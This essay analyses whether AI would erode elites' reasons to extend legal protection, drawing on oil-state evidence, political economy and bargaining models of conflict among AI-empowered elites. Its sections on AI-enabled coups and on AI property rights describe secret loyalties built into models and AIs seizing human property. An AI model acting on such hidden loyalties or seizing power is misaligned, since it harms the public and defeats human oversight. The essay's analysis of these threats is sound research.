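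If oil lets rulers ignore their people, losing it should make rulers more responsive to them. In *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments*, Andersen, Hamang and Ross (2022) studied 36 countries whose oil production had peaked and then fallen for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. Some of this reflects a wider trend, but after 15 years their democracy scores had risen by about 9 percentage points relative to the trend among oil producers.

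Government revenue began to fall a year after the peak, and protests and electoral competition increased. This fits the theory that rulers share power when they come to need people's taxes. It also fits the theory that elites respond to the threat of revolt, because a poorer government has less money to pay its soldiers. Like other measures of democracy, these scores do not measure whether ordinary people could get a fair hearing in court.

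Oil seems to do less harm to countries that are already democratic. Andersen and Ross cite studies that found it had no effect on democracies on average, and Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, conclude that large recent discoveries have not fundamentally transformed politics in Guyana. People who already have rights may therefore keep them when their government finds another source of money. But Norway still needed its workers and taxpayers after it found oil. By Ross's figures, its fuel exports were worth 13 percent of national income in 1995, compared with 46 percent in Kuwait.

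### Investors, citizens and migrants in the Gulf

The legal protection that the Gulf monarchies offer people depends on what the rulers need from them. The monarchies compete for foreign investors, who can take their money elsewhere. In 2004 Dubai set up a financial district with its own commercial laws and English-language courts, and recruited experienced judges from England and other common-law countries. Since 2011, companies with no connection to the district have been able to choose these courts for their contracts. The courts do not hear criminal cases, so they cannot protect an investor who is prosecuted for criticizing the government. Wang found a similar division in China, where courts improved for foreign investors but not for dissidents.

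The governments of Qatar and the United Arab Emirates need their citizens' work less than anyone else's. Citizens are only about a tenth of the population, and most of those with jobs work for the state. They generally get free education, free health care and help with housing, and they pay no income tax. The rulers could safely give them much less. Their generosity suggests that governments can treat people well without needing their work.

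But the rulers still have reason to want citizens' loyalty, because they rely on citizens to run ministries and command soldiers, and they worry about unrest. In 2011, as revolts spread through the Arab world, Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion in new spending on housing, jobs and other benefits. Bahrain, which had less money, faced mass protests that year. It suppressed them with help from Saudi troops and with police it had recruited abroad, so it did not depend only on its own citizens for force.

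The ruler can also take away the citizenship on which these benefits depend. Kuwait's emir suspended its elected parliament in 2024. Over the following year the government withdrew citizenship from tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had gained it by marrying Kuwaitis. Citizens who receive money from the state but cannot make it obey the law are more like a patron's clients than people with rights.

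Migrants do most of the work and make up most of the population in Qatar, the Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain. Under the sponsorship system, known as *kafala*, a worker's right to live in the country has traditionally depended on his employer. If he complains or goes on strike, the employer can have him deported and hire someone else from South Asia or Africa. The Gulf economies could not function without migrants as a group, but employers can easily replace any one of them. Migrants would have to act together to use that dependence as leverage, and the law mostly prevents them from forming independent unions.

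Some of the rules have improved. In 2020 Qatar, under international scrutiny as it prepared to host the football World Cup, let most migrants change jobs without their employer's permission, and the following year it introduced a minimum wage for all workers. Saudi Arabia also made it easier for many migrants to change jobs in 2021, but left out domestic workers, who are among the most isolated. But since July 2025, Kuwait has required foreign workers in private companies to get their employer's approval before leaving the country.

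Migrants have had more success when their own governments could withhold labour on their behalf. In 2018 the Philippines stopped sending workers to Kuwait after the murder of a Filipino maid. Kuwait then signed an agreement that let domestic workers keep their passports and phones.

The Gulf's migrant majority is therefore easy to replace but still needed. Most also came by choice, for higher wages than they could earn at home, and they have another country to return to. People who were no longer needed in their own country would have no foreign government to bargain for them and nowhere else to go.

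## Which reasons for extending law would survive AI

AI could make most of a rich country's citizens dispensable if machines did their work, generated the government's revenue and served as its soldiers and police. But the powerful have extended law for several reasons, and AI would weaken some of them more than others.

In *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026), von Knebel works through a similar list for democracy. He grouped explanations from political science, economics and security studies for why democracies arose and lasted, asked how large-scale automation would affect each group, and found reason to worry about all of them. The review does not test the theories on new data, so its forecast is only as reliable as those theories. It also concentrates on reforms that rulers began themselves and sets revolutions aside, which tends to make fear of revolt look less important.

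### Work and talent

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because those people earn them money and can affect whether they stay in power. A government that gets its revenue from its citizens' work gains by giving them schools, roads and reliable courts, because these make them more productive. If AI does the same work more cheaply, those investments no longer bring a return. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, by analogy with the "resource curse" of oil states.

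Some jobs may always need people. Most parents, for example, would probably want a human teacher. Drago and Laine reply that this preference gives a government no economic reason to fund schools, since the pupils will never bring it any revenue.

They think even exceptional people would lose their leverage. Today, rich investors have to share their gains with talented founders and scientists, who are rare, hard to identify and often unwilling to work on someone else's project. Anyone who could pay for the computers could instead run copies of an AI scientist.

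Some Prussian lords freed their serfs early because frightened people do careful work badly, and AI could also solve that problem. But elites have often coerced people because they needed workers. If machines farmed an estate better, nobody would have a reason to tie people to it, though the owner might still want them off the land.

In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) distinguishes full automation from "quasi-automation", in which firms still need very highly skilled people. He thought quasi-automation more likely, though he would not say when it might come. Under quasi-automation, employers would still have a reason to respect the rights of a skilled minority, which could enlarge the elite without protecting anyone else.

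### Investment

The need for investment is more likely to survive. Drago and Laine expect companies to keep trading land, energy, computers and robots with one another, so they would still want courts that enforce contracts. How many people this protected would depend on how many owned something worth investing. Boix thinks a few very rich people may own most AI if it is expensive to develop and use, but many people could run small automated businesses if it makes machines cheap.

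Boix also expects AI to make wealth easier to move abroad. Owners who can escape high taxes have less to fear from poor voters, so they may be readier to accept democracy. Von Knebel is less hopeful, because data and computing power may resemble oil, which owners cannot move abroad. Both could be right, since a company can copy a model to another country quickly but cannot move a data centre. In either case, the government's reason to offer fair treatment applies to owners. Dubai's commercial courts show that a government can serve investors well while giving migrant workers much less.

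### Taxes

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments serve citizens partly because they cannot function without citizens' taxes, labour and military service. This dependence may matter more than elections. If AI systems produced most of a country's income, the government would depend more on those systems and the profits they generated.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, use a formula from the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood to show how far taxes on work could fall. Let α be the share of national income that goes to capital, and let ε measure how strongly the taxable income from work responds to taxation. The most that a government can raise by taxing work, as a share of national income, is

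(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46 percent when capital receives 40 percent of income, and below 10 percent when capital receives 90 percent.

The government could still raise money by taxing AI. Irwin and colleagues propose a surcharge on the use of AI models, set as a percentage of the price of tokens, the small units of text that a model reads and writes. The country where people used the model would collect the tax, so countries without AI companies could also collect revenue.

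Such a tax could pay for courts and pensions, but it would not restore the leverage taxpayers once had, because the money would come from AI companies and their customers, and a person living on a state pension has little revenue to withhold. Irwin and colleagues think governments must adopt the tax before they lose their incentive to care for citizens. The tax would therefore help only if voters or moral conviction kept governments spending the money on people.

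### Soldiers, police and revolt

Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which human police and soldiers restrain a government. The government cannot badly mistreat the families and communities they come from, because the police and soldiers might overthrow it or let others do so. They can also refuse particular orders. Replacing them with automated forces would weaken both restraints.

Von Knebel similarly expects governments with automated weapons to have less reason to offer people political rights in return for military service. He does not expect drones to replace everyone in the armed forces soon, and notes that governments may still need citizens' taxes to pay for wars.

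The same machines would make revolt less likely to succeed, and surveillance could stop it before it started. Boix points out that dictators usually know little about what their subjects think, because people hide their opinions. With better information, a ruler can arrest a few organizers instead of attacking a crowd, which takes fewer resources and provokes less anger. China had 176 million surveillance cameras by 2017. Surveillance would also weaken Holmes's explanation for why rulers tolerate free speech, which is that they need to know what is going wrong.

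AI could strengthen the fear of revolt in other ways. If a small group owned nearly everything, the poor would have more to gain by seizing it. Von Knebel also cites a prediction that autonomous weapons will become widely available to groups outside government within about twenty years. Elites might then have to make concessions again, though terrorists and criminals could use the same weapons.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolt was the main cause of democracy. He notes that countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic, and that well-armed Libyans still needed NATO's air power to remove Muammar Gaddafi. This is weak evidence against the theory, because strikes and riots can harm elites even when the government would win a battle. Frightened elites conceded reforms in Sweden in 1918 and Britain in 1867, though neither population was heavily armed.

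### Rivalry among elites

Of the reasons for extending law, AI would weaken rivalry the least, as long as elections continued. A party that needs votes has a reason to please voters, even if they produce little. Drago and Laine think politics may be one of the careers AI affects least, because most people will want human politicians.

But rivalry has often brought new elites into politics, and Drago and Laine expect AI to make it harder to join the elite. Investors might fund hundreds of AI-run companies without needing a human founder. In Ansell and Samuels's account, newly rich merchants and industrialists demanded protection against the state. If few people became newly rich, that pressure would fade.

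Rivalry between countries could also start to work against ordinary people. Governments once competed partly by raising large armies and educating their workers. Drago and Laine suggest that a government that taxed AI to give everyone an income might fall behind one that spent the money on more AI. This would be a serious danger if countries were closely matched, but a country with a comfortable lead could provide the income without falling behind.

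### Conviction and the people who apply the law

Moral conviction does not depend on whether other people are useful. Drago and Laine give three reasons why states came to care more about people over the past few centuries: liberal ideas, growing wealth, and the incentives that AI threatens. They expect AI to increase wealth and to affect liberal ideas in complicated ways.

British voters paid heavily to suppress the slave trade though they needed nothing from the captives, so moral conviction can be enough to protect people with no leverage. But those voters had leverage over their own government. In a country where a few people controlled the economy and the police, the convictions of those few would matter most.

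Law also depends on the people who apply it. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to play a larger part in drafting laws and perhaps deciding cases. An AI judge might ignore a defendant's family connections more reliably than a human judge, which would make enforcement more impersonal. But whoever controlled the AI might be able to change thousands of decisions at once, with no clerk or magistrate to object. Laws written with AI could also become so complicated that people would need AI to understand them.

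Rulers with automated police would also have less need than Thompson's eighteenth-century landowners to persuade people that the law was just.

### Taking away law that people already have

These arguments mostly concern why elites would extend legal protection to people who lack it. In rich democracies nearly everyone already has it, and taking it away may be much harder than refusing to grant it.

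Boix's evidence is encouraging, but it stops in 2007. He counts 69 cases since 1800 in which a democracy became a dictatorship. Half were in countries with incomes below $2,500 per person, a third were in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none were in countries above $10,000. But in 2022 the European Parliament declared that Hungary, where income per person was above $10,000, had become an "electoral autocracy".

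The larger problem is that the rich democracies in Boix's data all needed their workers, even oil-rich Norway. Von Knebel also cites research suggesting that wealth helps prevent a slide towards autocracy but does not help stop one that has begun. Only about a fifth of democracies that began to slide avoided a breakdown.

Second, Boix argues that voters would still have power while AI was changing the economy. People who lost their jobs could elect politicians who promised to retrain them or block the technology. He calls this "re-equilibration". If AI created a permanently unemployed class, he would also consider giving every child some capital at birth, paid for by a tax on robots.

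He accepts that this works only if the shock is not too sudden and politicians still answer to voters. In the United States, the richest 0.01 percent of households gave 10 to 15 percent of campaign contributions until the early 1990s, but 40 percent in 2012. Employers' interests may change too. Twentieth-century firms benefited when governments paid for education and health care, because they needed capable workers. AI companies that hired few people might oppose that spending.

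Kulveit and colleagues think elections could continue while mattering less. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass and what existing laws mean, and people outside those systems would struggle to check the answers. The government would also have less to lose by ignoring a protest.

If so, voters would have the most power before their work lost its value, and would need to use it then to secure lasting protection. Drago and Laine doubt that institutions alone would last, so *The Intelligence Curse* recommends spreading technology that keeps people economically useful. But this conflicts with their account of competition, in which companies that keep their workers lose to companies that replace them. Governments might have to make full automation expensive or illegal, which would again depend on voters.

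Boix is more worried about poorer countries. Many attracted factories by offering cheap labour, and companies could move production back to rich countries once robots did the work. Poorer countries would then lose jobs and income, and they have weaker institutions to protect their people.

### Cheap protection and free lawyers

Great wealth could make it easier to keep protecting people. In *Democratic capitalism at the crossroads*, Boix points out that incomes are now ten to fifteen times higher than when industrialization began, and thinks this should soften the political effects of automation. He also cites a study in which high development cancelled out inequality's harm to democratic stability. He attributes this to very rich people hardly noticing higher taxes.

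Whether rich people become more willing to support everyone else as they get richer depends on whether others ask for a fixed sum or a share of income. Suppose a rich man earns 100 and pays 10 towards courts, police and a basic income for everyone else. If his income rises to 1,000 and the bill stays at 10, his tax rate falls from 10 percent to 1 percent. But if voters want a tenth of his income, he pays 100 and may resent it as much as before.

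Plenty and oligarchy could exist together, although Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* calls capture by oligarchs "a tiny shoreline of possibilities" between annihilation and unlimited plenty. Citizens of some Gulf monarchies live comfortably but have no reliable way to make their rulers obey the law. Some resources would also remain scarce. Kulveit and colleagues warn that AI systems might use land and energy more productively than people do and make both too expensive for them. To protect people, the powerful would then have to go without something they wanted, as Georgia's settlers would have had to go without Cherokee land.

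AI might also help ordinary people defend their legal rights. It already drafts contracts and analyses legal documents, and a tenant who cannot afford a lawyer might use it to sue his landlord. This could extend legal protection in practice wherever courts are fair. It would help less where officials ignore the courts, as Georgia's did after the Supreme Court upheld Cherokee rights in *Worcester v. Georgia*.

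Protesters could also use AI to organize, but Boix reports little evidence that earlier digital technologies helped opposition movements bring democracy to authoritarian countries. He thinks AI mostly favours whoever is already in power. Strong democracies may be able to stop governments and companies from abusing it, while dictatorships may become harder to remove.

### How much the powerful still need people

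The powerful still depend heavily on people. Kulveit and colleagues put labour's share of American national income at around 60 percent and say it has been fairly stable for over a century. Boix, however, cites a fall from about 64 to 58 percent after the mid-1980s, which began long before today's AI.

Governments do not yet depend on AI for revenue either. According to Drago and Laine, corporate taxes provided 11.5 percent of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. By comparison, oil provides about 30 percent in Norway and 75 percent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine suggest watching for rich countries' revenues to start looking like those of resource exporters.

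Job market evidence shows a narrower change. Irwin and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and others that found unemployment rose by 16 percent among people starting their careers in jobs exposed to AI but stayed the same among experienced workers. This fits Drago and Laine's prediction that companies would stop hiring junior staff before dismissing senior ones, though it does not prove that AI was the cause.

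Companies are also spending heavily on AI, but that does not show how much human work AI has replaced. According to a 2026 White House report cited by Irwin and colleagues, investment in AI added 1.3 percent to American output in the first half of 2025. The report gives estimates of AI's effect on world output that range from 1 to 45 percent.

Highly skilled work may be less safe than Boix expected. Drago and Laine report that the best AI models solved 4.4 percent of a set of real programming problems in 2023 and 49 percent by the start of 2025.

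However, solving a set problem is easier than running a long project. Drago and Laine expect AI to take longer to master work that requires long-term planning or is hard to judge objectively.

Forecasts of when most people might become dispensable vary widely. Drago and Laine quote the researcher Matthew Barnett, who guessed that there was a one in three chance that wages would fall below subsistence before 2045, and a two in three chance that they would before 2125. Drago and Laine also wrote in 2025 that some heads of AI companies thought AI that could outperform people at most economically valuable work might arrive as early as 2026. Irwin and colleagues think that AI replaces human labour entirely only in the most extreme forecasts.

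These dates are little help in estimating when a government could do without soldiers and police. Drago and Laine think robots that can do general physical work are further away than AI that can do office work, so governments may still need people to patrol streets and guard buildings after they have stopped needing most accountants. During that period, people who had lost their economic leverage could still frighten a government if its human soldiers and police might refuse to fire on them.

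## Whether AI-empowered elites would keep common rules among themselves

Members of an *AI-empowered elite*, a small group that controlled advanced AI and needed few human helpers, would still have reason to fear each other. That fear might lead them to accept common rules, but fear can also lead people to get rid of their rivals.

### Why rivals might leave each other alone

*Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, models a ruling group in which each member has a certain amount of power. Any members who together hold more than half of the group's power can remove the others and take their share. Nobody can make a binding promise, so partners in one purge may turn on each other in the next.

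Suppose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two could remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then hold more than half of the remaining power and could remove his partner. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to take part, so all three survive.

If a fourth member with a power of 10 joins them, the original three hold 12 of the total 22. They can remove him safely, because once he is gone none of them will dare to join another purge. He cannot save himself by making a deal with one of them, since that person would expect to be his next victim. But if the newcomer has a power of 13, he holds more than half of the total of 25 and can rule alone. The other three therefore have to act before his power reaches 12, and he has good reason to hide how fast it is growing.

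Small groups are not always stable in this model. If six members had almost equal power, the strongest three would have slightly more than half and could remove the other three. Seven almost equal members would be stable, because any smaller majority would be open to a further purge, and the members likely to be purged next would refuse to join it. Nobody can measure the power of real AI companies precisely enough to apply these numbers to them, but the example suggests that gaining or losing one rival could greatly affect a group's stability.

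The model also assumes that people judge each other's power correctly. After Lenin died in 1924, Zinoviev and Kamenev sided with Stalin against Trotsky, whom they considered more dangerous. Stalin then turned on both of them with Bukharin's help, later turned on Bukharin, and had executed all three by 1938. They had worked with him for years and still underestimated him. Judging a rival's strength could be even harder if that strength came from an AI system that only he had tested.

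### When power shifts quickly

The coalition model treats each person's power as fixed, but AI could change it quickly. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) shows how such a change can lead two parties to fight even when each knows exactly how strong the other is and both would be better off at peace.

Suppose A and B share an income of 1 a year for ten years. A has an even chance of winning a fight this year, but B is about to acquire better AI, and from next year A's chance will be only one in ten. A fight destroys a fifth of all the income that remains, and the winner takes the rest. If A fights now, it can expect

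0.5 × 10 × 0.8 = 4

If A waits, B can let it have the whole of the first year's income. But B could then fight for the other nine years' income and expect 0.9 × 9 × 0.8 = 6.48, so nobody would believe a promise by B to accept less than that. The most A can get by waiting is

1 + (9 − 6.48) = 3.52

A gets even less if B can dictate terms after the first year. B will then offer only the 0.72 that A could expect from fighting at that point, which leaves A with 1.72 in total. In both cases A does better by attacking now, although peace would leave them 10 to share and a fight leaves only 8.

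Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) found the same problem in theories of coups, civil wars and wars between states, and in Acemoglu and Robinson's theory of revolution. Bargaining fails when the amount one side can expect from a fight grows in a single period by more than the parties would save by not fighting. In the example, the amount B can expect rises by 2.48, from 4 to 6.48, while keeping the peace saves only 2.

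For parties who expect a long future and care about it almost as much as the present, Powell's condition becomes very simple. Let d be the share of income that fighting destroys, and Δ the increase in the rising side's chance of winning. The other side will attack first if

Δ(1 − d) > d

If fighting destroys a fifth of everything, Δ has to be more than 0.25. If it destroys only a twentieth, a Δ of just over 0.05 is enough. Wars usually destroy a great deal, but a quick coup, or a cyberattack that disabled a rival's computers, might not. AI could therefore make agreements among elites less stable by making it less destructive to break them.

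Fearon points out that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. Good intentions don't help much, because the stronger side will be able to demand more and will have no reason not to. An AI company that trusted its competitor never to use violence might still worry about the terms it would get in two years.

The speed of the change matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning fell by a tenth each year and reached one in ten after four years, B could credibly offer A up to 5.52, and A would have no reason to attack.

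However, a slow shift in power might keep the peace without preserving common rules. Powell describes a model of Fearon's in which each piece of territory that one state gives up makes the other slightly stronger. The two fight only if a single concession would change the balance sharply, such as giving up a mountain pass without which the country is much harder to defend. Otherwise, the stronger state keeps asking for a little more, and the weaker one keeps giving way because accepting each demand is no worse than fighting. An elite could lose all its rights in this way without ever having a good moment to resist.

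Some weapons also give an advantage to whoever uses them first. Fearon compares this with two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who prefer peace to a gunfight. Suppose A would win 70 percent of the time if it attacked first, but only 40 percent of the time if B did, and each side would lose the equivalent of a tenth of the prize by fighting. A needs at least 60 percent of the prize to leave B alone, and B needs at least 50 percent to leave A alone. Those shares add up to 110 percent, so no division satisfies both.

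The prospect of losing future dealings does not restrain the gunslingers either, because a gunslinger who has been killed cannot refuse to trade with his killer. This is a problem for Wallis and North's view that the prospect of such losses can hold a coalition together. But Fearon thinks first-strike advantages are rarely this extreme. Even in 1914, when European leaders greatly overrated the benefits of attacking first, they did not conclude that no agreement could prevent war.

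Sudden shifts in power may be rare too. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, write that economic growth has hardly ever produced shifts that were both large and rapid. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that AI could produce one, and that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The risk depends on how much a short lead would be worth. If the leading companies stay a few months apart and those months make little military difference, the danger is small. But if the leader could use its AI to improve its AI much faster than its rivals could, the same few months might give it a decisive advantage.

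### Who removes dictators

Autocrats have usually faced more danger from members of their own regimes than from the public. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings overthrew 32, and another 30 gave way to public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

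These figures show that many dictators depended on people who could remove them, and a ruler who knows this has a reason to treat his colleagues well. But the insiders in Svolik's data had to break the rules to remove their leader, so the figures are also evidence that common rules worked badly among them. The figures leave out leaders who died in office or stepped down under the regime's own rules, so they do not measure how likely a typical dictator was to face a coup.

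Svolik thinks allies often fail to restrain a ruler because they cannot see everything he does. He can take power in small steps, and by the time they are sure of his intentions he may be too strong to remove. Regular meetings of a party committee or council help because members can compare what they know.

Rulers also protect themselves, sometimes in ways that make them govern much worse. *The Political Economics of Non-democracy* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) describes how rulers who fear palace coups and uprisings choose loyal people over more competent ones for jobs that require competence. A ruler with AI systems that were both loyal and competent would not face this choice. He could run ministries and security services well without promoting anyone able to replace him.

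### Companies, armies and the doorstep conditions

North and colleagues think certain conditions made elites' promises reliable, and AI would weaken some of these conditions more than others. In rich democracies, companies and states already outlive their leaders, and courts mostly treat large companies alike. AI gives the courts no obvious reason to stop doing so.

Yet an organization that legally exists independently of its leader can still depend on him in practice. OpenAI's board had the legal right to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within five days. The employees decided the dispute because the company could not work without them. If AI systems did their jobs, whoever controlled those systems would win such a dispute, and the company's charter might matter only if the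 systems followed it.

The larger threat is to political control of the military. An automated army might obey whoever held its passwords. That person would then not need armed followers, who in Wallis and North's account can always unite against a ruler.

Human soldiers can help stop an illegal order by hesitating, even if they don't refuse it. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers moved slowly and avoided confronting the crowd. Within hours, 190 members had reached the chamber and voted unanimously to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon the following April, it partly credited the passive behaviour of soldiers and police for that outcome. If machines had carried out the same orders at once, the members might not have had time to vote.

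Some rules among elites could survive even if one faction controlled the armed forces. The owners of AI companies might still use impartial courts for contract or patent disputes, as foreign investors do in China, but be unable to sue that faction. The faction would decide whether the courts stayed impartial.

### Seizing power with AI

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine how a small group could use AI to take control of a country, including an established democracy. They consider heads of government, military officers and the leaders of AI companies. They argue that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could do much of what those others do.

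"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three main dangers. Leaders could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that are openly loyal to them instead of to the law. Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that other organizations use without knowing about it. A few people could have sole access to AI that is much better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion or developing weapons.

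All three would weaken democracy and also the rules elites keep among themselves. A secret loyalty would be especially damaging, because members of the elite couldn't be sure their own AI systems would obey them in a crisis. They might respond by refusing to use anyone else's AI, or by acting before their rivals were ready.

Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments and companies forbid AI systems to help with coups, test them for hidden loyalties and make sure that no single person controls the most capable ones. If these measures worked, AI could be a better safeguard than human soldiers, whom a commander can frighten or mislead. Much would depend on who could change the systems' instructions. The argument is also hypothetical, since no coup so far has relied on AI in this way. A plot to install a secret loyalty could fail if a single engineer reported it.

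Most elites would have good reason to support such safeguards while nobody knew who would win. But in Wallis and North's model, a coalition member stops preferring a shared right once his chance of ruling is high enough. An AI company that moved clearly ahead might lose interest in common rules for the same reason.

### Reasons to expect restraint

AI-empowered elites might have more to lose from a conflict than earlier elites did. Their wealth would depend on data centres, chip factories and power stations, which are expensive and easy to damage. If fighting would destroy half of everything, Powell's condition for an attack could be met only if someone's chance of winning rose by more than 100 percentage points, which is impossible. This protection would fail if an attacker could capture the equipment intact.

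Greater wealth alone would not stop A from fighting. If AI made everyone in the example a hundred times richer, A would get 400 by fighting and at most 352 by waiting. Wealth would help only if people cared less about each extra gain as they got richer. Someone who could already buy everything he wanted might see little point in risking it to double his fortune. But people also compete for status and for the final say over what happens, and two rivals cannot both have the final say, however rich they are.

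A few parties can negotiate and notice cheating more easily than many can. AI might help them detect cheating by checking computer records, tracking chip purchases or spotting unusual military activity. Members of a ruling group would then be more likely to notice a gradual seizure of power while they could still stop it.

However, better information cannot solve a commitment problem. Powell notes that disputes can become more dangerous as each side learns about the other. In his example, Britain became more willing to fight Germany in the 1930s as it became more certain that no concession it could accept would satisfy Hitler. In the ten-year example, A and B already know everything about each other's strength, and A still attacks.

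The rising side could solve the problem by giving away some of its new strength. Fearon points out that European states that gained territory sometimes allowed their rivals compensating gains, which gave the rivals less reason to attack. A leading AI company could similarly share its models or computing power with competitors, but this would also give more people access to dangerous technology.

Rivals might also build AI systems that acted only on joint instructions, and put them in charge of weapons or data centres. These systems could enforce common rules among rivals who have no higher authority over them. But nobody has shown that this would be safe, and every party would have to trust the people who trained and maintained the systems.

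Competition between countries might encourage restraint at home. A government that arrested the heads of its best AI companies could fall behind a foreign rival, much as a king who ruined his nobles might lose a war. But foreign conflict can serve one faction at the expense of the country. In one of Powell's models, a ruling faction fights because victory would help it stay in office.

For example, suppose a country could keep 65 out of a disputed 100 by settling, or fight a war with a 70 percent chance of winning 90. The war is worth 63 on average, so the country should settle. But whichever faction is in office takes 80 percent of what the country gets and leaves 20 percent to its rivals. The current faction has a 30 percent chance of staying in office after a settlement and 90 percent after a victory. It can expect about 25 from settling and 47 from fighting, so it chooses war.

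AI-empowered elites are most likely to keep common rules if several of them remain strong, their relative power changes slowly, and nobody can win by striking first without heavy losses. Venice's nobles kept their rules for five centuries partly because they stopped any family from acquiring its own army. If one member of a group were rapidly pulling ahead, the rules would be much less likely to last, because the others would be tempted to attack him early, and if they waited too long, he would no longer need their agreement.

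### The agreements of 2026

AI companies have started making promises about their behavior, though these are weak evidence of what they would do with much more power. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, for the industry to coordinate the pace of progress, and for governments to cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it.

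Embedded evaluators could make it harder for a company to hide a sudden advance, and hidden advances are one reason rivals might strike early. But the evaluators would need the company's permission to be there, so it could ask them to leave just when its competitors most needed to know what it was doing.

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. No court can enforce it. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. However, Open Magazine's *Super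 Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding.

Officials met the companies again on 3 December to set dates, as Reuters reported in *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for checking that its models did not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways". The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

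The accord has one feature of law among elites, since its commitments are the same for six competitors. Rules do not always need a strong enforcer. The Nuer, for example, relied on a chief who could not punish anyone. A public list of commitments and deadlines might similarly help the companies, their investors and the government agree on when someone has broken a promise.

But the accord mainly concerns the safety of each company's own models. It does not stop one company from gaining a decisive lead, or set rules for how the others may respond if it does. Each company hires its own auditor, and the commitments have so far required companies to give up little compared with what a clear lead in AI might be worth. They also don't limit the government, which already has an army and could gain the most from automating it.

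## Whether rules among elites would protect everyone else

Even if the members of an AI-empowered elite kept common rules among themselves, they could decide that those rules applied only to their own group. But if robbing outsiders also made insiders less safe, the elite might leave the majority alone out of self-interest, even if it no longer needed them.

### The fear of being next

Guive Assadi, who works for the AI company Mechanize, makes this argument about AI systems in *The case for AI property rights*. Assadi wants future AIs to be able to earn wages and own property, so that they would have something to lose if property became insecure. Each AI would then hesitate to rob humans because it might be the next victim. If property did become insecure, even an AI that kept its own would find less to buy, because others would stop working and investing.

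Assadi's main example is Alaska, where everything except federal property is worth roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a war. He thinks they hold back partly because they care about Alaskans, but mainly because nobody else would feel their own property was safe afterwards.

Alaska is a weaker test than it looks, because if other Americans divided that $1 trillion equally, each would get only about $3,000. Few people would wreck their constitution for that, but a group of 1,000 people dividing the same sum would get $1 billion each.

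Assadi also points to Russia, where the Bolsheviks confiscated factories, land and grain after 1917. He said on episode 48 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, that industrial output fell by 80 percent and the grain harvest by 40 percent. A civil war caused some of this damage. The Bolsheviks were also robbing the people who grew the food and ran the factories, so the collapse is weak evidence about the effects of robbing people who produce nothing.

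Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, raised a similar objection. If humans did no useful work, AIs could take property from the useless and leave everyone else alone. Assadi replied that today's useful AIs would eventually become obsolete too and have only their savings to live on, so they would have good reason to oppose a rule that let others rob the useless. The best AIs might never expect to become obsolete, but they might still refrain from robbing the useless if they relied on weaker AIs that would then refuse to work for the same wages.

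Assadi accepts that his argument would fail if one AI became far more powerful than everyone else, or if AIs could cooperate so well that they no longer needed property law. It would also fail if AIs agreed to respect only each other's property. He guesses that the risk of a catastrophe such as human extinction or slavery would be 5 to 10 percent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not.

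Assadi also thinks taking part of a weaker group's property can be profitable. Thomas Jefferson wanted American Indians to take up modern farming and then give up most of their land in partly forced sales. Assadi considers this plan economically rational, though he does not claim it was just.

Two related arguments depend less on fear. Peter Salib, a law professor who discussed his work in AXRP episode *44* (2025), and Simon Goldstein have proposed giving AIs rights so that they can trade peacefully with humans. According to Assadi, their proposal assumes that AIs will want to buy human labour, so it would not help people whose work nobody needed. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks AIs will obey human laws if that is easier than the alternatives. He compares them to American workers with six-figure incomes, who hand over roughly a fifth of their pay to old people because becoming outlaws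 or emigrating would be worse.

### From AIs to human elites

These arguments concern how AIs would treat people. The fear of being next would restrain a human elite only if its members believed that they or their families could become outsiders.

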